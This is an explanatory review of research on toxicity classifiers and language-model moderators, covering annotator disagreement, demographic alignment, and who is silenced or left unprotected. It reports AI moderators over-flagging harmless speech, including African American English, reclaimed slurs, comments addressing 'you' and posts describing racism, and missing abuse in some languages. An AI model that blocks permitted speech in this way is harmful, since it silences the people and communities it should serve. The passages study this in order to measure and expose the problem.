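1. They run a topic model, an algorithm that finds sets of words that tend to occur together. They tried between 2 and 20 topics and kept 13, the number that best predicted the words in the comments. Each comment becomes a mixture of these topics.
2. For each annotator, they make a table with 13 rows for the topics and five columns for the labels, from "very toxic" to "very healthy". Every comment adds its mixture of topics to the column for the label that the annotator gave it. The resulting 65 numbers are the annotator's fingerprint.
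3. They compare fingerprints by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common.
4. They look for clusters of annotators with similar fingerprints, which they call position mining.

An invented example with two topics and two labels shows what the third step measures.

| Annotator | Insults, toxic | Insults, harmless | Sources, toxic | Sources, harmless |
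|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Ben | 16 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Cleo | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

To compare Ana with Cleo, multiply their numbers column by column, add up the results, and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

(8×4 + 2×6 + 1×0 + 9×10) / (√150 × √152) ≈ 0.89

Ana and Ben have a similarity of exactly 1, because Ben labelled twice as many comments in the same proportions. Ana and Cleo score 0.89, although Cleo called insults toxic half as often as Ana did.

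The method loses some information. It treats the five labels as unrelated categories, so confusing "toxic" with "very toxic" counts as much as confusing it with "very healthy". Cambo and Gergle call this simplification somewhat naïve. Two people can also have identical fingerprints but disagree about every insult they both read, if one calls half of the insults toxic and the other calls only the remaining half toxic.

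### Two clusters and an argument about acupuncture

Position mining produced two main clusters of annotators, one of 1,730 and one of 900. The clustering algorithm leaves out anyone who doesn't fit well, and about 960 of the 3,591 annotators seem to have belonged to neither cluster.

Cambo and Gergle judged the clusters by their silhouette score, which compares how close people are to their own cluster with how close they are to the nearest other one. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and 0 means overlapping ones. The mined clusters scored 0.37. When they grouped the same annotators by demographic traits, every grouping scored below 0.02.

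This comparison favours the mined clusters, because an algorithm built them to be cohesive and dropped the people who would have lowered the score. A score of 0.37 is also modest. The low demographic scores are more informative, and they fit the finding by Orlikowski and colleagues that an annotator's gender, age or education adds almost nothing once a model has that person's labels.

Cambo and Gergle looked for what divided the clusters by counting words from 210 categories, such as swearing and ridicule, in the comments each annotator called toxic. They then read comments on which the clusters disagreed. In one, an editor told another to shut up, called them a racist and said they were too xenophobic to understand acupuncture. The larger cluster rated it "very toxic" and the smaller one rated it a "healthy contribution".

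Cambo and Gergle suggest that the larger cluster may value civility above the quality of the article, while the smaller one accepts crude language from an editor who is trying to improve the article. They connect this to a survey in which 56 percent of men thought it more important to speak their minds freely online than to feel welcome and safe, while 63 percent of women thought the opposite. They disclose that they prefer communities where people feel welcome and safe.

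The word counts give this interpretation only weak support. The categories that separated the clusters most included negative emotion, ridicule and swearing, but also children, business, toys and driving. The gaps were all about the same size. At the cut-off that best separated the clusters, the share of annotators above it differed by 19 percentage points for negative emotion, the widest gap, and by 15 for the 25th category on the list.

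A simpler explanation is that one cluster called more comments toxic, whatever they were about. Because the counts were totals, that alone would raise the count in every category, and so would having labelled more comments. If the smaller cluster found some set of comments more toxic than the larger one did, that would be evidence that the two had different standards rather than applying the same standard more or less strictly.

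The result for any single comment is also unreliable. Each comment had about ten labels, and the smaller cluster contained a quarter of the annotators, so that cluster's judgement of the acupuncture comment probably comes from two or three people.

### Where the data scientist and the models landed

Cambo chose his 97 comments to cover the full range, from those the clusters agreed on to those they disagreed on most. He used the original instructions and kept notes.

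Many comments were hard to label because they were one side of a quarrel. In one, an editor accused another of breaking Wikipedia's civility policy and quoted the policy's examples of rude remarks. In another, an editor complained that the CIA kept deleting his links. Annotators may see him as defending the article or poisoning the discussion, depending on whether they find his claim plausible. Cambo also hesitated over a comment about "free people of color" in colonial Virginia, because he knew that writers had used academic language about race to do harm and couldn't tell whether this was an example.

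His fingerprint fell in the larger cluster, as he expected, but near the border with the smaller one. He later thought this might be because he had been lenient towards editors who repeated someone else's profanity to complain about it. He also found that many of his labels had no obvious connection to the values he would have said he held. Other members of the clusters might have found the same about their own labels, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring values from the clusters.

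Cambo and Gergle then placed classifiers on the map, using simple models that gave each word a weight. Models trained on one cluster's labels mostly landed near that cluster. Models trained on everyone's labels moved considerably when the researchers changed one setting, which controls how closely a model can fit its training data. Builders usually choose this setting to reduce errors, without asking whose judgements it favours.

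A builder would normally select the models that best predicted the most common label, but few annotators made judgements similar to those models'. Cambo and Gergle suspect that combining the labels had created a perspective "not well aligned with anyone".

A model can have a pattern of answers that nobody shares and still be the best available compromise. Suppose three annotators label three comments, and each calls a different one harmless and the other two toxic. The majority label is then toxic for all three comments, although no annotator labelled them all that way. A model that gives the majority labels matches each annotator on two of the three comments, while any two annotators agree with each other on only one.

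The map can't show whether that happened here. It reduces 65 numbers per annotator to two dimensions, which distorts distances, and Cambo and Gergle warn against reading too much into it. A direct count of how often each model agreed with each annotator would be better evidence. The case study also placed only one data scientist and no Wikipedia editors on the map, so it compares the classifiers with their annotators rather than the people whose comments they would classify.

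### Perspective and annotators' beliefs

Sap and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Perspective, a classifier that websites were using. In October 2021 they collected its scores for the 571 posts in their second study. For each belief they had measured, they split the annotators at the average into a high and a low group and calculated how closely Perspective's scores followed each group's ratings.

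For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale (0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (0.17). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 6 percent of the time (p = 0.056), just above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

Sap and colleagues say the result suggests that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts much as people with racist beliefs do. A correlation can't establish that, because it measures whether scores rise and fall together and would stay the same if all of Perspective's scores were lower by the same amount. A less troubling explanation for the gap is that people who score low on the scale may rate nearly all anti-Black posts as very racist, which would leave little variation for any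 classifier's scores to correlate with.

The gap also appeared only in ratings of how racist the posts were. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of how offensive the posts were, which is closer to what Perspective is meant to measure.

The results for posts in African American English were statistically stronger. Perspective's scores followed women's racism ratings more closely than men's, by 0.22. They also followed the ratings of people who believe in one correct English more closely than those of people who don't, by 0.14. The scores followed white annotators' ratings more closely than Black annotators' by 0.08, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

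The researchers made 80 such comparisons, and 13 met the usual standard of significance. Chance alone would produce about four. Perspective probably matched some annotators better than others, but any one of these gaps could be due to chance, and Sap and colleagues describe the exercise as a pilot.

### Do language models side with a demographic group?

Platforms and researchers are replacing classifiers like Perspective with general language models, which learned from far more than toxicity labels, and the question of whose judgements they match applies to these models too. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to answer it, compared datasets and models with the judgements of volunteers from many countries. Overall, the datasets and models best matched the judgements of white, Western, younger and college-educated people.

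*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion, partly from the same data. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all since superseded, on four labelled datasets. Two concerned toxicity: 299 social media posts that 1,082 people had judged for *NLPositionality*, and 2,095 comments from the Wikipedia dataset. The other two concerned the offensiveness of comments and the politeness of emails. Each model labelled every text using three wordings of the prompt, and the researchers checked whether its answer matched each annotator's.

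The models did not consistently favour any group:

| Labels | Annotators the models agreed with more often |
|---|---|
| *NLPositionality*, toxicity | People who were not white, not men, or had not been to college |
| Wikipedia, toxicity | Men |
| Social media comments, offensiveness | White people and people who had not been to college |

All the differences were small. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference between two groups, the results ranged from 0.46 to 0.55. The level of disagreement among human annotators about a text was a far better predictor of the models' agreement with them than any demographic trait.

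Within each dataset, the three models usually leaned toward the same group's judgements, which suggests that the leaning comes more from the labels than from the models. Binns and colleagues also found that their classifiers matched men's labels better than women's in the Wikipedia dataset. Those classifiers used very different and much simpler technology, so the shared result supports this explanation.

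Differences in method may also explain part of the conflict with *NLPositionality*. Brown and colleagues point out that the earlier study asked people about hate speech but gave the language models a broader description that also covered rude and unreasonable language. A model's labels could then differ from people's simply because the questions were different.

Brown and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that researchers who label text with language models need not worry much about underrepresenting particular groups. They averaged over all the texts in a dataset, so a model that matched one group's ratings of slurs and another's ratings of swearing could appear equally close to both. They also put everyone who was not white into a single category. They tested gender, race and education but not beliefs, although Sap and colleagues found that people's ratings were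 more strongly linked to their attitudes to race and free speech than to their gender or race.

### How readily language models flag

A model can also differ from people by being stricter or more lenient than nearly everyone. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) separated this general strictness from other differences. They tested four closed models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and five open ones that anyone can download (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.5).

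The models answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. More than 11,000 people had already answered the same questions about a collection of 50,070 social media comments. Sachdeva and Boudol used a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that puts comments, questions and raters on one scale. It assumes that the odds of a rater choosing one answer over the next milder one depend on four numbers:

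log(odds) = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, and δ is how hard the question is to satisfy, which varies because more comments are insulting than genocidal. α is the rater's own threshold, so a rater with a lower α flags more, and τ is the extra step up to the stronger answer. If one rater has an even chance of saying yes to a question, another whose α is one unit lower will say yes about 73 percent of the time, since 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹) ≈ 0.73.

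All nine models had a lower threshold for calling a comment hateful than the median human rater. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag fewer comments (r = 0.52), though capability accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that newer training methods or finer judgement might explain the trend.

The models' strictness depended on the question, so a website could not fully correct for it by raising its threshold. They applied the general label "hate speech" more broadly than their other answers would predict, and were less likely to label a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence. They seem to have interpreted the extreme questions more literally than people did.

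The models' strictness also depended on which group a comment was about. Using 5,990 comments about 14 groups, Sachdeva and Boudol estimated how far each model's threshold for each group differed from its usual one. The difference was significant for 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its general strictness would predict, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. They generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. For comments about Black people, the more capable models mostly flagged less readily and the less capable ones more readily.

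A single higher threshold would therefore still over-flag comments about Muslims relative to comments about gay people, at least by the standard of the human raters as a whole. Muslim or gay readers might have a different standard, and the study doesn't compare the models with either group separately.

Even the order of the questions affected the results. When the researchers put genocide first and the mildest question last, the four least capable of the nine models became significantly less likely to flag comments. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of rating a comment as more hateful fell by almost half. The order of a questionnaire might also shift a human rater's threshold, but a site that writes its own prompt could change its moderation standard this way without noticing.

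### Comments that say "you"

More surprisingly, language models and crowd workers differ in how they judge the way people address one another. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Yue and Vance compared seven language models' judgements with crowd workers' labels for 1.25 million comments on news sites. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic, and 7.6 percent of the comments met that threshold. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22 percent of the comments, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27 percent of a 5 percent sample.

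Haiku made far more false positives when a comment contained "you" or a related word such as "your". Among comments the crowd called harmless, it flagged 12 percent of those with no such word and 51 percent of those with four or more. A single human rater, judged against the other raters, flagged 6 percent and 10 percent. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

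The other models had the same tendency. To remove differences in general strictness, Yue and Vance also had each model flag about as many comments as the crowd did. The last column of the table shows the resulting ratio of each model's flag rate for harmless comments with four or more second-person words to its rate for those with none. Kappa again measures agreement beyond chance.

| Model | Agreement with the crowd (kappa) | Flagging with four or more, compared with none |
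|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.33 | 4.3 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.31 | 5.1 times |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 3.3 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.30 | 5.0 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.26 | 3.6 times |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.24 | 4.0 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21 | 3.3 times |

Models that agreed more with the crowd did not necessarily show less of this bias. Qwen agreed with the crowd least but tied for the smallest ratio. A builder who chooses the model with the highest kappa could therefore get one of the worst for people talking directly to each other.

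Comments containing "you" might simply be ruder, so Yue and Vance changed only the pronouns. In harmless comments with one second-person word, such as "Did you even read the source before deleting my paragraph?", switching that word to the third person lowered Haiku's flag rate by 4.8 percentage points and Sonnet's by 7.1. Changing "they" to "you" in comments that had no "you" raised both models' flag rates.

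The models might instead be flagging real hostility that the crowd missed. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, though most people would consider it an insult, and an insult is arguably worse when aimed at the reader. But the models also over-flagged comments in which no rater had found anything wrong, not even a mild insult. Among these, Haiku's flag rate still rose from 8 percent for comments with no second-person words to 43 percent for those with four or more. A few overlooked insults could hardly explain so large an increase.

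The bias can change research conclusions. Replies deep in a thread contain the word "you" more often than the comments that start it. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. A researcher relying on Haiku would therefore conclude that arguments escalate.

Yue and Vance tried to correct this by telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, but the false rise became steeper. It became steeper still when they let the model reason at length before answering. Showing Haiku the comment that a reply was answering also worsened the rise among replies. Giving it eight labelled examples slightly improved its overall agreement with the crowd but also increased the false rise.

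Haiku also over-flagged comments containing "you" on Reddit, the social network Gab and Wikipedia talk pages. When the researchers asked it about personal attacks on talk pages, it flagged harmless comments with "you" 7.8 percentage points more often than those without. Wikipedia editors have to address one another to settle what an article should say, so a moderator with this bias would interfere with ordinary collaboration as well as quarrels.

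### One model against another

A platform that distrusts one model could run several and take a vote. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

*xList-Hate* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which language models often disagreed markedly about the same content. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers had models including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3.5 apply the written policy of Bluesky, a social network. Two models usually cited similar rules when they reached the same decision, but tended to cite different ones when they disagreed. For Gemma and Gemini, the correlation between how often each model cited each rule was 0.87 when they agreed and 0.48 when they disagreed.

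One post mocked Christian beliefs in crude language. Gemma classified it as intolerance and Qwen as rudeness, and both answers were defensible under the same written policy. Two of the researchers independently reviewed such disagreements and often differed on which model was right (kappa = 0.27). For the post about Christians, one accepted both answers and the other preferred Gemma's.

But models can also agree with one another more than they agree with people. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) tests how models judge replies that push back against hate speech, which is a different task from spotting toxicity. When OLMo 2 32B had to choose the better of two replies, its average agreement (kappa) was 0.39 with other language models and 0.11 with human experts. The gap mostly disappeared when the models scored replies one at a time, partly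 because many models gave every reply the same score.

A vote between models can settle cases where they split, like the post about Christians, but it can't correct errors they share. All seven models in Yue and Vance's study over-flagged "you", and all nine in Sachdeva and Boudol's called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. Adding more models of the same kind would make such verdicts more consistent, but no closer to the judgement of anyone in the conversation.

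## Who is harmed when the classifier's standard is not their own?

A classifier that applies someone else's standard can harm people in two ways. Over-flagging silences them, because the site hides or rejects comments that they and their readers find acceptable. Under-flagging leaves them exposed to comments they find toxic. The same person can suffer both harms. For example, a site might reject a gay man's joke to a friend and then show him a stranger's insult.

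Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, trace both harms to systems that judge a message by its wording instead of by what it does. Their examples come from HateCheck, a set of test sentences that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. "We fought hard for queer rights" and "That's only natural for a queer like you" both contain "queer", but only the second is an attack. The four models in the original HateCheck test, two of them commercial services, labeled only about 18 to 40 percent of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs correctly. They labeled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

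### Identity terms and mock insults

Perspective initially tended to treat identity terms as toxic, even in harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", according to a 2018 paper by Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw that Hartmann and colleagues describe. Dixon and colleagues proposed testing for this with artificial sentences that differ by one word. If "I am a gay man" scores higher than "I am a tall man", the identity term must be responsible. Jigsaw published the failure and later ran a public competition on it, which few commercial providers would have done.

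In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran Perspective on tweets by prominent American drag queens and found that a significant number of the accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. One likely cause is what linguists who study LGBTQ speech call "mock impoliteness", in which people trade insults with friends as a way of coping with hostility from others. The comparison shows that a site ranking accounts by average toxicity could rank the drag queens as more toxic than people who express white nationalism in polite language, though it doesn't show that any platform removed the drag queens' posts.

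### African American English

The best-documented case of over-flagging concerns African American English (AAE). In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues studied two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets and census data to distinguish words typical of AAE from words typical of "white-aligned" English. In both collections, tweets that looked more like AAE were more likely to have a toxic label. The correlation was 0.42 with "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

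They then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets not used in its training. They also ran both classifiers on two more sets of tweets, one sorted by estimated dialect and the other by the race the tweeters had reported in a survey.

| Measure | AAE tweets or Black authors | White-aligned tweets or white authors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly called "offensive" (smaller collection) | 46.3 percent | 9.0 percent |
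| Wrongly called "abusive" (larger collection) | 26.0 percent | 4.5 percent |
| Average probability of "offensive", by dialect | 38.7 percent | 18.5 percent |
| Average probability of "offensive", by reported race | 20.0 percent | 13.5 percent |

A builder who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The classifier behind the 46.3 percent figure correctly labeled 94.3 percent of AAE tweets and 87.5 percent of white-aligned ones. It could be so accurate on AAE tweets because crowd workers had labeled nearly all of those in the collection offensive. The published figures imply that at most one in eight had any other label, so the classifier had few chances to flag one wrongly.

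The errors behind the 46.3 percent include any hateful tweet that the classifier called merely "offensive", because the collection had a separate label for hate speech. The last two rows avoid this problem, but they depend on the assumption, which Sap and colleagues state, that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

Perspective showed the same tendency in a December 2018 test. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6 percent for toxicity, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in AAE, scored 95 percent. Such pairs are extreme cases, and across 100,000 random tweets the correlation between AAE and Perspective's score was only 0.06, compared with 0.45 in the larger labelled collection.

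An experiment suggests that annotators were missing information. Crowd workers judged 1,351 tweets under one of three conditions: with no extra information, with the tweet's estimated dialect, or with its author's likely race. Without extra information, workers judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5 percent of the time. That share fell to 33.1 percent when they saw the dialect and to 30.1 percent when they saw the author's likely race.

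The instructions in the last two conditions also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. Some workers may have changed their answers because they learned something, and others because they could tell what the researchers wanted. Either way, the labels depended heavily on what the builders chose to show workers. That choice may matter more than the annotators' own race, since *Annotators with Attitudes* later found no significant difference between Black and white annotators' ratings of how offensive AAE posts were.

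The problem extended beyond those two collections. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. All five classifiers tended to label AAE tweets as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in standard American English.

### People who describe racism

Over-flagging can also silence people who report abuse. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Cinoo Lee and colleagues of real posts on a neighbourhood social network. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including then-recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism. Human users did the same, so a site could not solve the problem just by returning moderation to its members.

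The suppression also harmed people who had posted nothing. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw such a post being suppressed thought worse of the community and felt less like they belonged there. Lee and colleagues also found that reframing the site's guidelines partly helped, making people across the political spectrum less likely to silence these posts.

### Which faults remain in newer systems

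The dialect problem persisted after the classifiers of 2019. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) used text from YouTube, Twitter and interviews to test Perspective, Detoxify and several programs that score emotional tone. Most of the methods showed bias against AAE expressions.

*Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) compares five moderation services, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, on text that they should have allowed. Across the services, text related to an identity was still more likely to be blocked than other text. The nine identity groups included men, Christians, and white and straight people, so this error need not involve hostility to minorities.

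The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more mixed. The nine language models Sachdeva and Boudol tested generally flagged comments about gay people less readily than their overall strictness would predict, which suggests that the "I am a gay man" problem has eased or even reversed. The models could be flagging fewer harmless comments, missing more abuse, or both. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems the same hate speech and found that some flagged content that others accepted. These inconsistencies were especially large for some demographic groups, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work. A group's protection therefore depends partly on which company's system a site uses.

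Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current "guard" models (language models built for moderation), in eleven languages. They measured how well each system ranked harmful sentences above similar-looking harmless ones, and compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers. The systems did worse than the speakers in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages widened.

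Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a Swedish company, and they recommend systems that recognise harmful behaviour instead of words. Their test shows that existing systems often fail to distinguish the two. It doesn't show that the recommended kind of system would do better, because they didn't test one.

### Abuse that gets through

A low false-positive rate can hide how badly a classifier serves speakers of a language. A classifier that works very poorly in a language may flag almost nothing in it, so few speakers lose harmless comments, but they also get little protection from abuse. In a 2021 study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. At any usual threshold, a site would have removed only the English one.

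This failure can matter far outside comment sections. In 2023, Amnesty International reported that Meta's moderation systems failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, while its algorithms amplified that content. Sabadin and colleagues warn that making a classifier more sensitive won't help if it can't tell harmful speech from ordinary speech, because it would then silence more of the people it is supposed to protect.

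### A simulation of who gets protected

Chen and Lee tried to measure under-protection within one language. The Kumar survey had asked people how toxic each comment was and whether it should stay up, and they used the answers to the second question. After exclusions, they had 16,221 American respondents, 102,463 comments and about half a million judgements. They asked how well different teams of moderators would protect different groups of users.

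Each run of the simulation draws a team of 20 respondents in set proportions, such as 18 men and two women. Respondents rated about 31 comments each, so a team covers roughly 600 comments. For each comment, the program picks one team member who rated it and looks up what that person said. If the answer was "should be removed", the comment goes. If it was "should be allowed" or "depends on the context", the comment stays. The program then compares a group's average toxicity rating before and after the removals:

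protection = (average before − average after) / average before

Chen and Lee's measure of protection is the percentage fall in the average toxicity of the comments that remain after moderation, although they describe it as the share of perceived toxicity that moderation eliminates. Suppose women's average ratings for four comments are 4, 2, 1 and 1, for an overall average of 2. Removing the comment rated 4 lowers the average to 1.33, so women's protection is 33 percent. Removing a comment rated 1 instead raises the average to 2.33, so their protection is −17 percent.

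Chen and Lee ran 2,000 trials for each mix of moderators. As the share of men rose from 10 to 90 percent, women's protection fell from 22.5 to 12 percent. Lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) users had less protection than others until LGB people made up about 40 percent of the moderators, although they are only 6 percent of the American population in the study's benchmark survey. Black users' protection reached nearly 30 percent when most moderators were Black, but in almost every other mix they had the least protection of any racial group.

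Real moderator pools are unlikely to be 90 percent one group, so Chen and Lee also built four benchmark pools. One matched the general population, two matched people with and without moderation experience in a new survey, and the last matched Reddit's moderators, 76 percent of whom are men. Men had more protection than women with the Reddit pool (15.0 versus 12.1 percent) but less with the general-population pool (14.9 versus 17.5 percent). Across all four pools, protection ranged from 10.6 to 13.5 percent for Black users and from 9.3 to 11.4 percent for LGB users, compared with 14 to 18 percent for users who were not LGB.

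### Wanting removal and perceiving toxicity

Groups that want more comments removed do not always find comments more toxic. The table compares groups' responses to the same comments, holding age, education and politics constant. The odds of wanting removal are based only on comments on which respondents disagreed. Across all comments, respondents wanted removal just 15.4 percent of the time.

| Group | Compared with | Odds of wanting removal multiplied by | Difference in toxicity rating (scale of 0 to 4) |
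|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 1.19 | −0.03 |
| LGB people | Others | 1.10 | +0.28 |
| Black people | White people | 1.59 | +0.30 |
| Asian people | White people | 1.34 | −0.02 |
| Hispanic people | White people | 1.20 | +0.08 |

Women wanted 33 percent of the contested comments removed, and men wanted 30 percent removed. LGB people wanted 33 percent removed, compared with 31 percent for others. Hispanic people wanted 33 percent removed. Chen and Lee report 39 percent for Asian people and 35 percent for Black people, but their regression results put Black people first, so they may have swapped the two figures.

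Women wanted more comments removed than men did, even though they rated the same comments as very slightly less toxic. LGB people found comments clearly more toxic, but were only a little more likely to want them removed. But among people who rated a comment "very toxic", Black respondents were less likely than white respondents to want it removed, and LGB respondents were less likely than others. People whose own speech is often flagged may be warier of removal, though the survey didn't ask for reasons.

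A builder can't assume that toxicity ratings show what people want a site to do. The simulation has the same weakness, because it uses removal judgements for moderators' decisions but toxicity ratings to measure the result. If a Black user finds a comment very toxic but wants it left up, the simulation still counts leaving it up as a failure to protect her.

### How much the simulation can show

Moderators' tendency to protect their own group comes partly from how the simulation works. The moderator who decides whether a comment stays is also one of the people whose ratings measure the result, and people tend to remove what they personally find toxic. Even an arbitrary group, such as people born on a Tuesday, would therefore seem to protect its own members. Each comment had only about five ratings, and based on the published counts, about 59 percent of Black respondents' ratings were for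 comments that no other Black respondent had rated. When the moderator is the only Black respondent who rated a comment, the comment's "Black" rating is the moderator's own.

The problem is worst for Hispanic users, since about 87 percent of Hispanic ratings were for comments that no other Hispanic respondent rated. In the main simulation, Hispanic users' protection fell from 26.6 percent with the general-population pool to about 15 percent with the other pools. Chen and Lee also ran a version in which a model estimated how each respondent would have judged comments they never saw, so moderators mostly decided on comments that other people had rated. In that version, Hispanic users' protection fell by only 2.5 to 4 points.

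Chen and Lee used the same model to test majority votes, and moderators still seemed to favour their own group. With a majority vote of five, LGB users caught up only when about 70 percent of moderators were LGB, and Black users caught up with white users at about 60 percent. This check is not fully independent of the original data. The model at first understated group differences on the most toxic comments by about half, so Chen and Lee adjusted it to match how each group's removals rose with its ratings in that data, which brings back some of the built-in link.

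The low figures for Black and LGB users may also reflect how these groups use the scale. If moderation lowers one group's average rating from 1.00 to 0.83, that is a fall of 17 percent. If a second group rates every comment 0.3 points higher, removing the same comments lowers its average from 1.30 to 1.13, a fall of only 13 percent. Black and LGB respondents are the two groups in the table who rated comments about 0.3 points higher. They may well face more remaining toxicity by their own standards, but it doesn't follow that the moderators overlooked the comments that bother them most.

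The respondents also had no platform policy to apply. Röttger and colleagues found that detailed rules can greatly increase agreement between annotators, so the make-up of a professional team might matter less. The simulation does not train a classifier either. Binns and colleagues found that switching from men's labels to women's made little difference to the classifiers they trained, so differences between moderators may shrink once a classifier is trained on their labels.

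Finally, the measure counts protection for readers but not harm to the people whose comments are removed. One alternative rule removes a comment if any of five moderators would remove it. If each moderator would remove 15.4 percent of comments and their decisions are independent, this rule removes 57 percent of comments (1 − 0.846⁵). The true figure would be lower because moderators partly agree, but still far above 15.4 percent. Some of the people who lost comments would belong to the groups the rule was meant to protect.

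### Harm passed on to language models

A toxicity classifier can affect people who never use a site that runs it. Developers often remove unwanted text from a language model's training data. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind used Perspective for this, and that the AI company Cohere used a related method. The filter removes abuse, but also harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags. With a threshold of 0.7, it would drop "I saw his ass yesterday" and keep "I saw him yesterday".

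According to Hartmann and colleagues, a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues found that filtering training data for toxicity disproportionately removes African American English (AAE), LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs. A model trained on what remains has fewer examples of how these communities write, so it may be worse at understanding them and at writing as they do. People whose comments were removed by a classifier could then also get poorer service from a chatbot.

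The usual tests could miss this damage because researchers graded language models with Perspective too. A model that has seen little AAE will produce little of it, and its output will then get a lower average toxicity score from Perspective. The developer sees an improvement, although part of it comes from losing a dialect. Some projects used Perspective for both training and evaluation. For example, DExperts, a method for steering a language model away from toxic text, used Perspective's scores first as training labels and then to grade the result.

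The grades also varied with the version of Perspective. When researchers rescored the output of 37 models with a later version, the models' ranking in a well-known benchmark changed. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their account of this loop rests on qualitative evidence and a survey of papers, so the size of the harm is unknown. Developers could estimate it by training two models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and asking speakers of AAE to judge how well each understands them.

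## Whose judgements should define what counts as toxic?

A classifier that suits one group can silence another or expose it to abuse, so builders need a reason to prefer some people's judgements to others'. Some people propose taking the standard from a representative public, the people a comment targets, the community where it appears, the platform, the law, or each individual reader. Others would remove only threats and unlawful speech, regardless of who finds a comment offensive.

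An invented case makes these answers easier to compare. Theo, who is gay, comes last in his cycling club's hill climb. He writes on the club's forum that "this f-word was built for brunch", spelling out the slur for gay men. Theo and his friends have reclaimed the word and use it affectionately. Martin, another gay member, last heard it from the men who beat him up. Priya, who is straight and new to the club, doesn't know that Theo is gay and wonders what sort of forum she has joined.

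Deciding what to do about the joke involves three questions that are easy to confuse: whose experience is evidence of harm, who may set the rule, and who may apply it. In a dispute over a noisy bar, the neighbours' lost sleep is evidence of harm, the council sets a limit in decibels, and an inspector measures the noise. The neighbours know best how the noise affects them, but they aren't entitled to set the limit alone, because the bar's owner and customers also have a stake. The inspector isn't entitled to set it just because she is skilled at measuring noise.

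### A representative public

The argument for using the judgements of a representative sample of the public is democratic. A platform's rules limit what millions of people can say to one another, and people who live under a rule should have an equal say in it. They cannot all vote on every comment, but a random sample can stand in for them. A classifier should therefore reproduce that sample's judgements rather than those of whoever happens to use a crowdsourcing site.

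This works best if the public has a reasonably settled view. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, report a 2019 experiment in which 2,622 Germans and Americans acted as moderators. Each judged eight invented posts that attacked women, Muslim immigrants or a political camp. Germans wanted to punish the author of 90 percent of the most violent posts, such as "Women should be killed", and Americans 84 percent. But across all the posts, Germans wanted no action from the platform 37 percent of the time, and Americans 47 percent. "Women should be punched in the face" was among the six most hateful statements in both countries, but no more than 52 percent of participants wanted it deleted.

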